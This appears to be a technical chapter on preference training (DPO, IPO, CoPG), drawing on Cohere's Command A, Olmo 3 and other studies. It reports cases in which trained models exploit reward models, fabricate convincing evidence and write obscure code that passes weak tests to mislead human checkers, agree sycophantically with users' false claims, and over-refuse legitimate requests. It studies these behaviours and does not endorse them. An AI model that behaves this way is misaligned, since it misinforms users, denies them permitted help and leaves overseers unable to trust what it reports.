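In the alternating stages of polishing, Cohere used SRPO on the stored pairs and CoPG on the fresh completions. It found that this "ping-pong" improved alignment with human preferences, avoided regressions and reduced exploitation of the reward model. The account of polishing includes no figures, so it is hard to say how much better this was than online training alone.

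It plausibly helped because the online stage trains the policy on the reward model's scores for its current answers, including new kinds of mistake, and the next offline stage can correct the policy if it starts to exploit the reward model. The offline stage can do this because some of the stored pairs come from checks that a friendly tone can't influence, such as unit tests and known answers to mathematics problems. The extra SFT loss and the penalty for leaving the reference policy also restrain the policy during the online stage.

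### Why reversed pairs do so much damage

Cohere could tolerate some wrong solutions in SFT for mathematics but not in preference training, and the losses help explain why. If B slips into the SFT data, the assistant learns the invented approval rule, but it also learns the correct limit and deadline, which make up much of the answer. If B enters the preference data with the label reversed, the limit and deadline largely cancel out because they appear in both completions. The assistant then learns from the differences between A and B to add a rule, write more and drop the citation. The update also directly lowers the probability of the correct answer, which SFT on B does only indirectly.

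Reversed labels do more harm when the pairs are carefully matched. If the two completions differ only in the invented rule, a reversed label teaches the assistant only that rule.

DPO also gives more weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned. Suppose the gap between A and B has reached 8 in A's favour. In the next update, a correct copy of the pair has a weight of 0.31 and a reversed copy has a weight of 0.69, or 2.2 times as much. IPO has a similar problem. Once the gap has reached its target of 5, a correct pair has no further effect, but a reversed pair strongly pushes the gap towards −5.

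The effect of an error in CoPG's scores depends on the error's size, so it can be milder than the effect of a reversed label in IPO. With $\beta=0.1$, a reversed label in IPO sets a target gap of 5 in B's favour. If a reward model mistakenly scores B 0.2 points above A, CoPG's target gap is 2, but if it scores B 2 points above A, the gap is 20. For reasoning problems without human ratings, Cohere therefore used a mixture of programs and models to check which solution was correct before training on the pair.

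## How preference training changes behaviour

A finished model's scores reflect everything its developer did to it, including supervised fine-tuning, merging and reinforcement learning. Isolating the contribution of preference training requires testing the same model just before and just after that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports such tests for a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. These aren't enterprise models, but the tests show the effect of DPO more clearly than anything in Cohere's report. The Instruct model in the table answers directly, while the Think model reasons at length first.

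| Test | 32B Instruct, after SFT | 32B Instruct, after DPO | 7B Think, after SFT | 7B Think, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 94.4 | 92.4 |

DPO raised both models' chat scores, by 27.5 points for Instruct and 6.7 for Think. Its other effects were smaller and less consistent. Instruct became much better at mathematics and slightly less safe, while Think became safer but worse at mathematics.

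A further experiment separates the effect of comparing answers from the effect of seeing more of them. The developers fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter Think model on the preferred answers alone, which lowered its average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to train it to prefer the same kind of answers over those of a much weaker model, the average rose to 72.9, so the gain came from the contrast between the answers. A gain isn't guaranteed, though, since Yin and Shi found that pairs with a wide quality gap can make a small model lose much of its mathematical ability.

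### System prompts and formats

DPO did little to improve scores on the two instruction tests, which an enterprise customer would probably care about more than the chat score. It raised the IFBench scores of the Instruct models and lowered those of the Think models at both sizes the developers trained.

The likely reason is the choice of pairs. To improve Think's reasoning, the developers paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. For Instruct, they added multi-turn conversations and pairs labelled by a model judge.

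*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares sources of preference pairs more directly by using DPO to train one small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on several datasets. Before this training, the model scored 40.2% on IFEval.

| Source of the pairs | Change in IFEval score | Change in average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Preference mixture made for OLMo 2 1B | +9.23 | +3.18 |
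| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | +5.76 | +1.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | +4.32 | +0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | +0.36 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | −0.36 | +0.15 |

The answers in the Qwen3 pairs differ widely in quality, yet training on them barely improved this model's ability to follow instructions. The mixture that worked best came from a recipe that collects answers from many models and uses a judge to label them. Developers can't assume that any reasonable set of pairs will improve instruction following.

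System prompts are a harder test, because the user's request may conflict with the deployer's rules. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 58.0 after DPO alone and 78.7 after an expanded form of SFT. Using both raised the score to 83.2. SFT seems to have taught most of the behaviour, and DPO then improved it. However, adding DPO raised the score on one component test from 70.8 to 84.0 but lowered it on another from 92.8 to 84.4.

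This suggests fine-tuning the HR assistant before training it on preferences. If the model has never seen a two-sentence limit in a system prompt, both completions in a pair will probably exceed it, so labelling one as better can't teach the model to obey the limit. Fine-tuning on examples that respect the limit makes compliant completions more likely, and preference training can then penalise the remaining violations.

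Cohere used both methods to train Command A to obey system prompts, but doesn't report separate results for each. It tested the finished model on 22 business tasks, such as summarising meetings, extracting information and writing FAQs. Programs checked requirements such as word counts and valid JSON, while a panel of model judges assessed tone and natural language. Command A passed 94.2% of the checks, compared with 87.4% for the previous model, Command R+ Refresh. The two models differ in far more than their preference training, so the improvement is only weak evidence of that training's effect.

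Command A did not improve on its predecessor at every kind of instruction. In a test where English prompts ask for a reply in another language, it wrote every line in the requested language 93.0% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its predecessor.

### Tone and style

Cohere's best evidence about preference training comes from polishing, the last stage, which it also used to repair any damage from merging. Specially trained annotators compared Command A's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after polishing, without knowing which model wrote which. The win rate counts a tie as half a win.

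| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 300 | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, so that no competitor would have trained on them. Cohere asked for realistic requests with several parts, and used one of its older models to filter out the easy ones. A request for a summary with a length limit, for example, has two parts. The general prompts include requests to draft documents and suggest ideas. The reasoning prompts mostly need undergraduate science or mathematics, and the code prompts focus on analysis and debugging. Every prompt has a single turn, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves later in a conversation.

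Weighted by the number of prompts, the overall win rate rose from 37.9% to 49.2%. This 11.3-point gain is too large to be luck, because it is more than four times its standard error of about 2.5 points, assuming one independent judgment per prompt. The gains on general and reasoning prompts are less certain, because each is slightly less than twice its standard error.

How much of these gains came from preference pairs is harder to determine, because polishing also included supervised training and online reinforcement learning. Cohere found that a few ordinary SFT steps after a merge could restore many abilities to the level of the separate experts or above it. Code had suffered most from merging and gained most from polishing, so part of its 16.8-point gain may be recovery of what merging had lost. But the table also leaves out any contribution from the preference training the model received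 before the "before" measurement.

The final win rates may also be slightly inflated, because Cohere used human ratings to decide when to stop polishing. If it used the same 800 prompts for that decision, it would have tended to choose a version that happened to do well on them.

Annotators particularly liked how Command A followed requests for a certain format or style. They preferred it to Llama 3.3 70B on 63% to 72% of prompts, depending on the type of prompt, and considered it about equal to DeepSeek V3. It lost to GPT-4.5 Preview, most heavily on reasoning, where it won only 30.7% of the time. These competitors are now old, so the comparison with Command A's own earlier version is more useful.

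Preference training can teach a model unwelcome habits as part of a more pleasing style. For example, sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B after DPO, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

#### Training a feedback tool on teachers' choices

A model can learn the habits of one workplace from the staff who work there, but not from general annotators. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a tool that learned from teaching assistants on a university probability course and was used in two offerings of the course, with 330 and 289 students.

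For each student's answer, the tool showed the assistant two drafts of written feedback, one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one from GPT-4o. The assistant could choose a draft, edit it or write something new, and decided the grade separately. Choosing a draft produced one preference pair. An edited or new text produced two, because it counted as better than both drafts. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model on these pairs with DPO and used the updated model for the next assignment. On average, a round used 1,408 training examples and took about seven hours on three GPUs.

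Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared feedback without knowing where it came from. They preferred the DPO model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and rejected both in the remaining cases. They found the DPO model's feedback more specific and encouraging, though sometimes wordy. On a five-point scale for insight, it scored 3.13, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for an earlier Llama model that had received only SFT. Feedback from all three models was about equally natural.

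The DPO model's advantage over the SFT model can't be attributed to DPO alone, because the SFT model had learned from feedback in past courses, while the DPO model also had recent examples from the current one. Staff wrote many of those examples themselves. On the first assignment, teaching assistants wrote 71.2% of the feedback. If each of those texts produced two pairs and each chosen draft produced one, about 83% of that assignment's pairs had a human-written preferred completion. The DPO model may have learned as much from the staff's wording as from their choices between drafts.

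The results in daily use were more modest. On the second assignment, staff chose the DPO model's draft 29.7% of the time and GPT-4o's 21.1%. On the third, the two were nearly level, at 16.3% and 14.8%. A formatting bug and missing data spoiled the results for the fourth. On the fifth, the DPO model led by 27.5% to 13.8%, but staff still wrote 58.7% of the feedback themselves. The assignments and graders changed between rounds, so the trend is hard to interpret.

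A company that trained its HR assistant on staff edits in this way should also measure whether employees get correct information. Woodrow and colleagues measured what staff preferred but didn't test whether students learned more.

### Grounding in documents

The evidence is weakest for keeping to the supplied policy, the behaviour that matters most in the HR example. Cohere tested this with questions about workplace rules, company benefits and technical documents. Some document extracts were longer than 10,000 tokens, and some questions could not be answered from the extracts. People wrote the reference answers, and model judges decided whether the model was right to answer or decline.

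| | Command R+ Refresh | Command A |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on workplace policies (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 4.59 |
| Correctness on technical documents (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.86 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 78% | 96% |
| Accuracy on unanswerable questions | 95% | 91% |

Command A answered far more often when the documents contained the answer, and slightly more often when they didn't. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions was 91%, so it gets about one in eleven wrong. If an employee asks whether a manager must approve carried-over leave, and the policy doesn't mention approval, such an error could be the invented rule in completion B.

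Cohere trained its agents to use documents and tools, first with SFT and then with preferences between completions. It doesn't give separate scores for the two steps, so the change from one Command model to the next could come from either step or from a better base model.

In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, DPO raised scores on two tests that involve finding answers with tools. LitQA2, which asks about scientific papers, rose from 47.6 to 53.3, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, rose from 82.3 to 85.3. These tests reward a correct final answer, so a model could do better on them and still add an unsupported claim to a longer reply.

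Hosking and colleagues found that annotators often miss factual errors in assertive text, so general preference labels probably help less with grounding than with style.

### Refusals

Training that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests often makes it refuse more legitimate ones too, so a refusal rate is informative only when the developer measures it on both kinds of request.

#### Cohere's safety modes

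Cohere lets its enterprise customers choose between two safety modes through the system prompt. Both build on core rules about violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual abuse and sexual content. Under these rules, the model may give factual or educational information on these subjects, but it must not produce content that encourages or enables harm.

Contextual mode is similar, except that it allows sexual content. Strict mode makes the model avoid all of these subjects and profanity. For example, the model should answer a request for hate crime statistics in contextual mode but refuse it in strict mode. A journalist's editing assistant might use contextual mode, and a customer-service chatbot might use strict mode.

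For each mode, Cohere has one set of prompts that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two sets. If $a$ is the accuracy and $o$ is the percentage of legitimate prompts that the model refuses, the percentage of forbidden prompts that it correctly refuses is

$$c=2a-100+o.$$

Cohere publishes $a$ and $o$, and the formula gives the last column of the table.

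| Model and mode | Accuracy | Legitimate prompts refused | Forbidden prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A, contextual | 75.4% | 8.3% | 59.1% |
| Command R+ Refresh, contextual | 61.8% | 8.9% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contextual | 82.5% | 10.1% | 75.1% |
| Command A, strict | 87.5% | 10.2% | 85.2% |
| Command R+ Refresh, strict | 70.0% | 12.7% | 52.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strict | 89.6% | 10.4% | 89.6% |

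Command A refused many more forbidden prompts than its predecessor and slightly fewer legitimate ones. In contextual mode, however, it still failed to refuse about four in ten forbidden prompts. This is hard to see from the average accuracy across the two sets of prompts, because a model can reach 75% by doing very well on one set and poorly on the other.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was more accurate in both modes but refused slightly more legitimate requests. The over-refusal test was probably harder for Command A than for its competitors, since Cohere wrote the prompts by looking for ones that Command R+ Refresh wrongly refused.

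When Command A ran without a system prompt, a model judge rated 70.4% of its answers to risky prompts as safe, up from 30.2% for its predecessor. Over-refusal fell from 4.8% to 1.1% on XSTest, a public test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but over-refusal rose from 5.3% to 7.1% on Cohere's own, harder set.

#### What preference training did for safety

Cohere found that preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than SFT at making the model safer. This held for models with 8 billion and 111 billion parameters.

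The losses may explain part of this, but so may the choice of data. The safety expert's preference pairs favoured helpful answers, so training on them would reduce refusals. Cohere also says that polishing had the largest effect on how safely and helpfully Command A responded. This is a useful report from experienced developers, but Cohere gives no figures for the separate steps, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

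#### Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

A recent case seems to suggest the opposite. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how the company safety-trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Scale tested the model on FORTRESS, a benchmark with 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. A dangerous prompt might ask how to cause an accident at a chemical plant, supposedly for a training exercise, while its harmless counterpart asks for a summary of news about such an accident.

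The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from Scale's Red Team, a group that looks for ways to make models misbehave. With the model's thinking turned on, this lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages lowered the score to 15.3, but the model refused roughly 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts, which raised over-refusal from 8.0% to 12.5%. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop.

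These later stages included DPO but also used synthetic tasks and reasoning examples that Scale had generated with other models. Scale gives no score for the model just before DPO, so the last 5.5 points and the extra refusals could come mostly from the new examples, mostly from DPO or from the two together. To separate the two effects, Scale would need to train another copy on the new examples without DPO and test it on the same prompts.

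Scale built the benchmark and the training data, and it sells this kind of work, so an independent test would be valuable. The company deserves credit for reporting the rise in refusals as well as the fall in risk.

The Nemotron results are compatible with Cohere's. Cohere's preference pairs favoured answering, and Scale doesn't explain whether its pairs favoured answering or refusing. If many of Scale's pairs ranked a refusal above a dangerous answer, it would be unsurprising if training on them also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that look similar. The two companies also started from different models and used different tests, and Nemotron reasons before it answers.

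#### The same recipe on different models

The same preference data can have opposite effects. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, applied SFT and then DPO to several models that can write Arabic. Half of the 20,000 preference pairs favoured a refusal over a harmful completion. In the version reported below, the other half favoured a helpful answer over a refusal. They tested the models on 10,823 benign prompts and 1,254 harmful ones.

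| Model | Benign prompts refused, after SFT | After DPO | Harmful prompts refused, after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

The results for the two Qwen models largely fit Cohere's account. SFT had made them refuse more requests of every kind, and DPO then reduced over-refusal but made them somewhat less safe. ALLaM had a similar drop in safety, but its over-refusal barely fell. Llama became safer but over-refused more, as did Nemotron after its later stages.

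Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals alone can cause severe over-refusal. When Zbib and colleagues trained five models this way, three refused more than 80% of benign prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did within thirty. Adding helpful examples largely fixed this, but the best proportion of helpful examples differed between models.

DPO results can also vary widely between similar runs. The researchers trained Llama twice on an earlier set of pairs, with the data file ordered differently each time. One model refused 29.5% of benign prompts and the other refused 74.8%. The training software reshuffled the examples, so the file order may not have caused the difference, and each run used only one random seed. An enterprise developer should therefore repeat a promising run before trusting it.

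A response can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without giving harmful help. A human review of 300 responses found 44 that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 gave harmful help, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. The fall in Qwen's refusals therefore somewhat overstates the loss of safety.

### When the same judge labels and grades

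Many of these scores come from model judges, and they can be inflated if the judge also helped to label the training data. Suppose a judge prefers friendly HR answers with an invented rule, like B, to correct ones, like A, in 80% of cases. An assistant trained on the judge's labels learns to write like B. When the same judge compares the new assistant with the old one, the new one wins about 80% of the time. The developer sees this as a large improvement, even though the new assistant gives employees more false information.

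Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models that learned from it. They used two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each to train its own copy of a small Mistral model, which they called its student. Both then judged the two students against each other. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-\bar w_1}{\bar w_1}+\frac{w_{22}-\bar w_2}{\bar w_2}\right),$$

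where $w_{11}$ is the win rate that the first judge gives its own student, and $\bar w_1$ is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. The second term does the same for the other judge and student.

When the students learned by SFT from answers the larger models had written, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good overall, this would mean that each won about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. With DPO, where the larger models only chose between sampled answers, the score was 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47%.

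Labels alone therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's taste than full answers do. This is reassuring for preference training, but many developers also use a model to write or revise the preferred completions, and the risk may then be closer to the one Li and colleagues found for SFT.

In the same experiments, much of the bias came from the style and layout of the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. Judges did little better than chance at identifying their students' answers, so the bias doesn't depend on a judge recognising its student. It was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on open-ended ones, such as writing tasks. Tone is therefore among the hardest qualities to test with a related judge.

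Olmo 3's 27.5-point gain in chat could partly reflect the judge's bias towards a related model's preferences, because a GPT model labelled many of its preference pairs and AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. But the leakage score for DPO on AlpacaEval was only 2.7%, so this bias could probably explain only a small part of the gain. A style preference shared by all strong judges would be harder to detect, because comparing two judges cancels out any preference they share.

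Cohere trained Command A on the reward model's scores, so a rise in those scores alone would be poor evidence of improvement. The human comparisons with GPT-4o are much better evidence, although the people who made them could share some tastes with the people who rated the training data.

Even an unrelated judge can measure the wrong thing. In the teacher-feedback study, GPT-4o scored written feedback on qualities such as correctness and tone. On average, it gave the DPO model's feedback 0.724 out of 1, the teachers' 0.682 and its own 0.664. It didn't favour itself, but it rated the DPO model above the teachers whose judgment the model was meant to learn. Those teachers still chose to write most of the feedback themselves.

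Asking a judge model to be fair doesn't remove its bias. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on comparisons with known human verdicts. Its mistakes favoured models that had learned from GPT models 17.8 percentage points more often than they favoured the others. The gap was 18.3 points with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it most, to 7.3.

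For the HR assistant, the developer could keep a few hundred questions out of training and have people check the answers against the policy, counting the unsupported rules in each. A judge from another model family could still compare tone. If the new version scores higher on tone but its answers contain more unsupported rules, the developer should reject it.

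## What preference labels fail to capture

Counting unsupported rules separately from tone makes up for a gap in the labels. A preference label records which completion a person or model preferred, but not whether that completion is true or whether anyone else would have chosen it. Training can then amplify errors in the labels.

### Approval instead of correctness

An annotator who hasn't read section 4.2 of the leave policy can judge two HR answers about it only by how they sound. Suppose annotators check the policy for six pairs in ten and judge the rest by fluency. Training can then raise the assistant's approval either by making its answers correct more often or by making its wrong answers sound right, and the second is easier when the facts are hard to get right.

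*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from a reward model built from either general chat preferences or judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each program, because they had noticed that people checking code mostly write a few simple tests. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

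| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In its arguments for wrong answers, the trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own tests, which its incorrect programs often passed.

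However, the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred tokens during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good.

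Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was hardly better than chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They didn't repeat the human study or re-run the other two cases, although they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

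The original result is therefore weak evidence about well-run preference training. It still shows clearly what happens when a reward model scores answers without the documents they depend on, a mistake an enterprise developer could easily make. For example, a reward model given the employee's question but not the leave policy can't penalise an invented approval rule.

Later work found the same tension in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised evaluators' satisfaction until more than 80% of answers got the top rating. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to answer more warmly, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30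 percentage points. That experiment tested training for warmth, not preference labels, but warmth is one of the things people reward when they can't check the facts.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. When a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% with a system prompt that put accuracy before agreement. About 400 people then used the default, the accurate version or one of two deliberately agreeable versions to discuss policy topics or improve emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. A developer who used those ratings as labels would train the model to be less accurate.

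The participants had no good way to reward accuracy, though. Their discussion topics, such as a four-day working week, had no correct answers, and the quality of their finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions. The ratings may mostly reflect the participants' reaction to a blunt manner, which a developer could soften without changing the facts.

The best remedy is to give labellers the means to check answers, which made a large difference in the Skywork project. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness rather than on substitutes for it, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But true labels are expensive, and longer answers take longer to check.

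### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement that the facts or the situation don't justify. Suppose an employee has eight unused days of leave, only five of which carry over, and asks an assistant, "I can carry all of these over, right?" If the assistant agrees, the employee will be pleased at first but will later lose three of the days.

The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Lambert's textbook cites a reply that encouraged a user who claimed to be God. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

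OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for a sycophantic model update. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

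Cohere is unlikely to repeat this exact mistake because it rarely sees how its customers' employees rate answers, but a customer that tunes its own copy of a model on those ratings could easily repeat it.

#### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree more with false claims. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the claim. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over those answers, and $m_0$ the average over answers that correct the user. In the notation used here, the best policy for the reward agrees with probability

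$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above every correction. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and the share of agreeing answers goes from 20% to 65%. If corrections score 0.2 points higher instead, the share falls to 3%. With the same bias towards agreement, a model that starts at 1% ends up at only 7%, so a model that already gives the correct answer a high probability is much safer. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical questions, where larger models resisted pressure from users much better than small ones. A company that chooses a small model to save money should test how often it agrees with users' mistakes.

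Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They scored the corrections higher for the rest, so they did not consistently favour agreement, but training on them would still make many mistakes worse.

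#### How much comes from people's preferences

The usual explanation is that annotators like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) tested this on three datasets of human choices, using a model judge to grade how much each answer validated the user.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
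|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest, and much of it was reasonable because the user was right. But the datasets differed sharply on claims about morals or relationships that the judge considered invalid. The more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The datasets also contain different prompts, so differences between annotators may not fully explain the gap. Even justified agreement carries a risk, because a model trained mostly on examples where the user is right may learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

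Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. The average change across all nine was close to zero.

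This is strong evidence that the last training stages aren't solely responsible, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Models supplied or labelled much of the preference data in these open recipes, so the comparisons provide little evidence about a reward built from users' thumbs-ups. Fine-tuning examples also often come from models that have had preference training, and could pass on its habits. The measured effect also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found increases of 2 to 4 points from preference training in Olmo 3 7B, while another 2026 paper found that DPO more than doubled the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement.

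#### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict.

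The effects on other decisions look milder. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money and forecasting share prices. They recorded each person's initial leaning before some of the participants consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who started with opposite leanings, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. They apparently learned something from the slanted advice and partly allowed for the slant.

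Participants also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and sycophancy showed no upward trend over time across 102 other models. Fears that market pressure will make models more and more sycophantic therefore look exaggerated. But these tasks differ from the HR case, where the employee relies on the assistant for a fact and may not hear an opposing argument.

#### Reducing sycophancy

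Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid and rebalancing it before training. For the HR assistant, this means including enough examples of employees who are wrong about the policy, with the correction as the preferred completion. Shapira and colleagues suggest, though they haven't tested it, that different people should write the prompts and judge the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

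They also derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example above the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the bias and leaves the share of agreeing answers at 20%. Their result is a proof, not a trained model, and the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement. It also removes only the increase. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is there before preference training begins, the developer has to clean the fine-tuning data as well.

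### Over-optimisation of the reward model

A reward model only approximates people's judgments, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large one scored the results.

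The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d=a/b$. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. The experiments were synthetic and used models that are now old, so the formulas are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the point where a current model would start to get worse.

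The peak is hard to predict from average scores because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose an employee makes a false claim, and nine in ten answers that agree with it score 0.4 points above the correction, while the tenth is so blatant that it scores 6 points below. Agreement then averages 0.24 points below correction, which looks safe. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, very light training with $\beta=10$ leaves that share just under 20%. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises to about 92%, because training drops the blatant answer and favours the other nine.

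Shapira and colleagues sampled increasing numbers of answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and reduced it where correcting answers did. More optimisation therefore isn't harmful in itself, and a developer can find the risky prompts beforehand by comparing the scores of agreeing and correcting answers.

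Over-optimisation can also produce absurd answers. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original story experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Anyone who read a page of the answers would have noticed the repetition. Errors that also persuade people are harder to catch, because the people checking the model make the same mistakes as the reward model.

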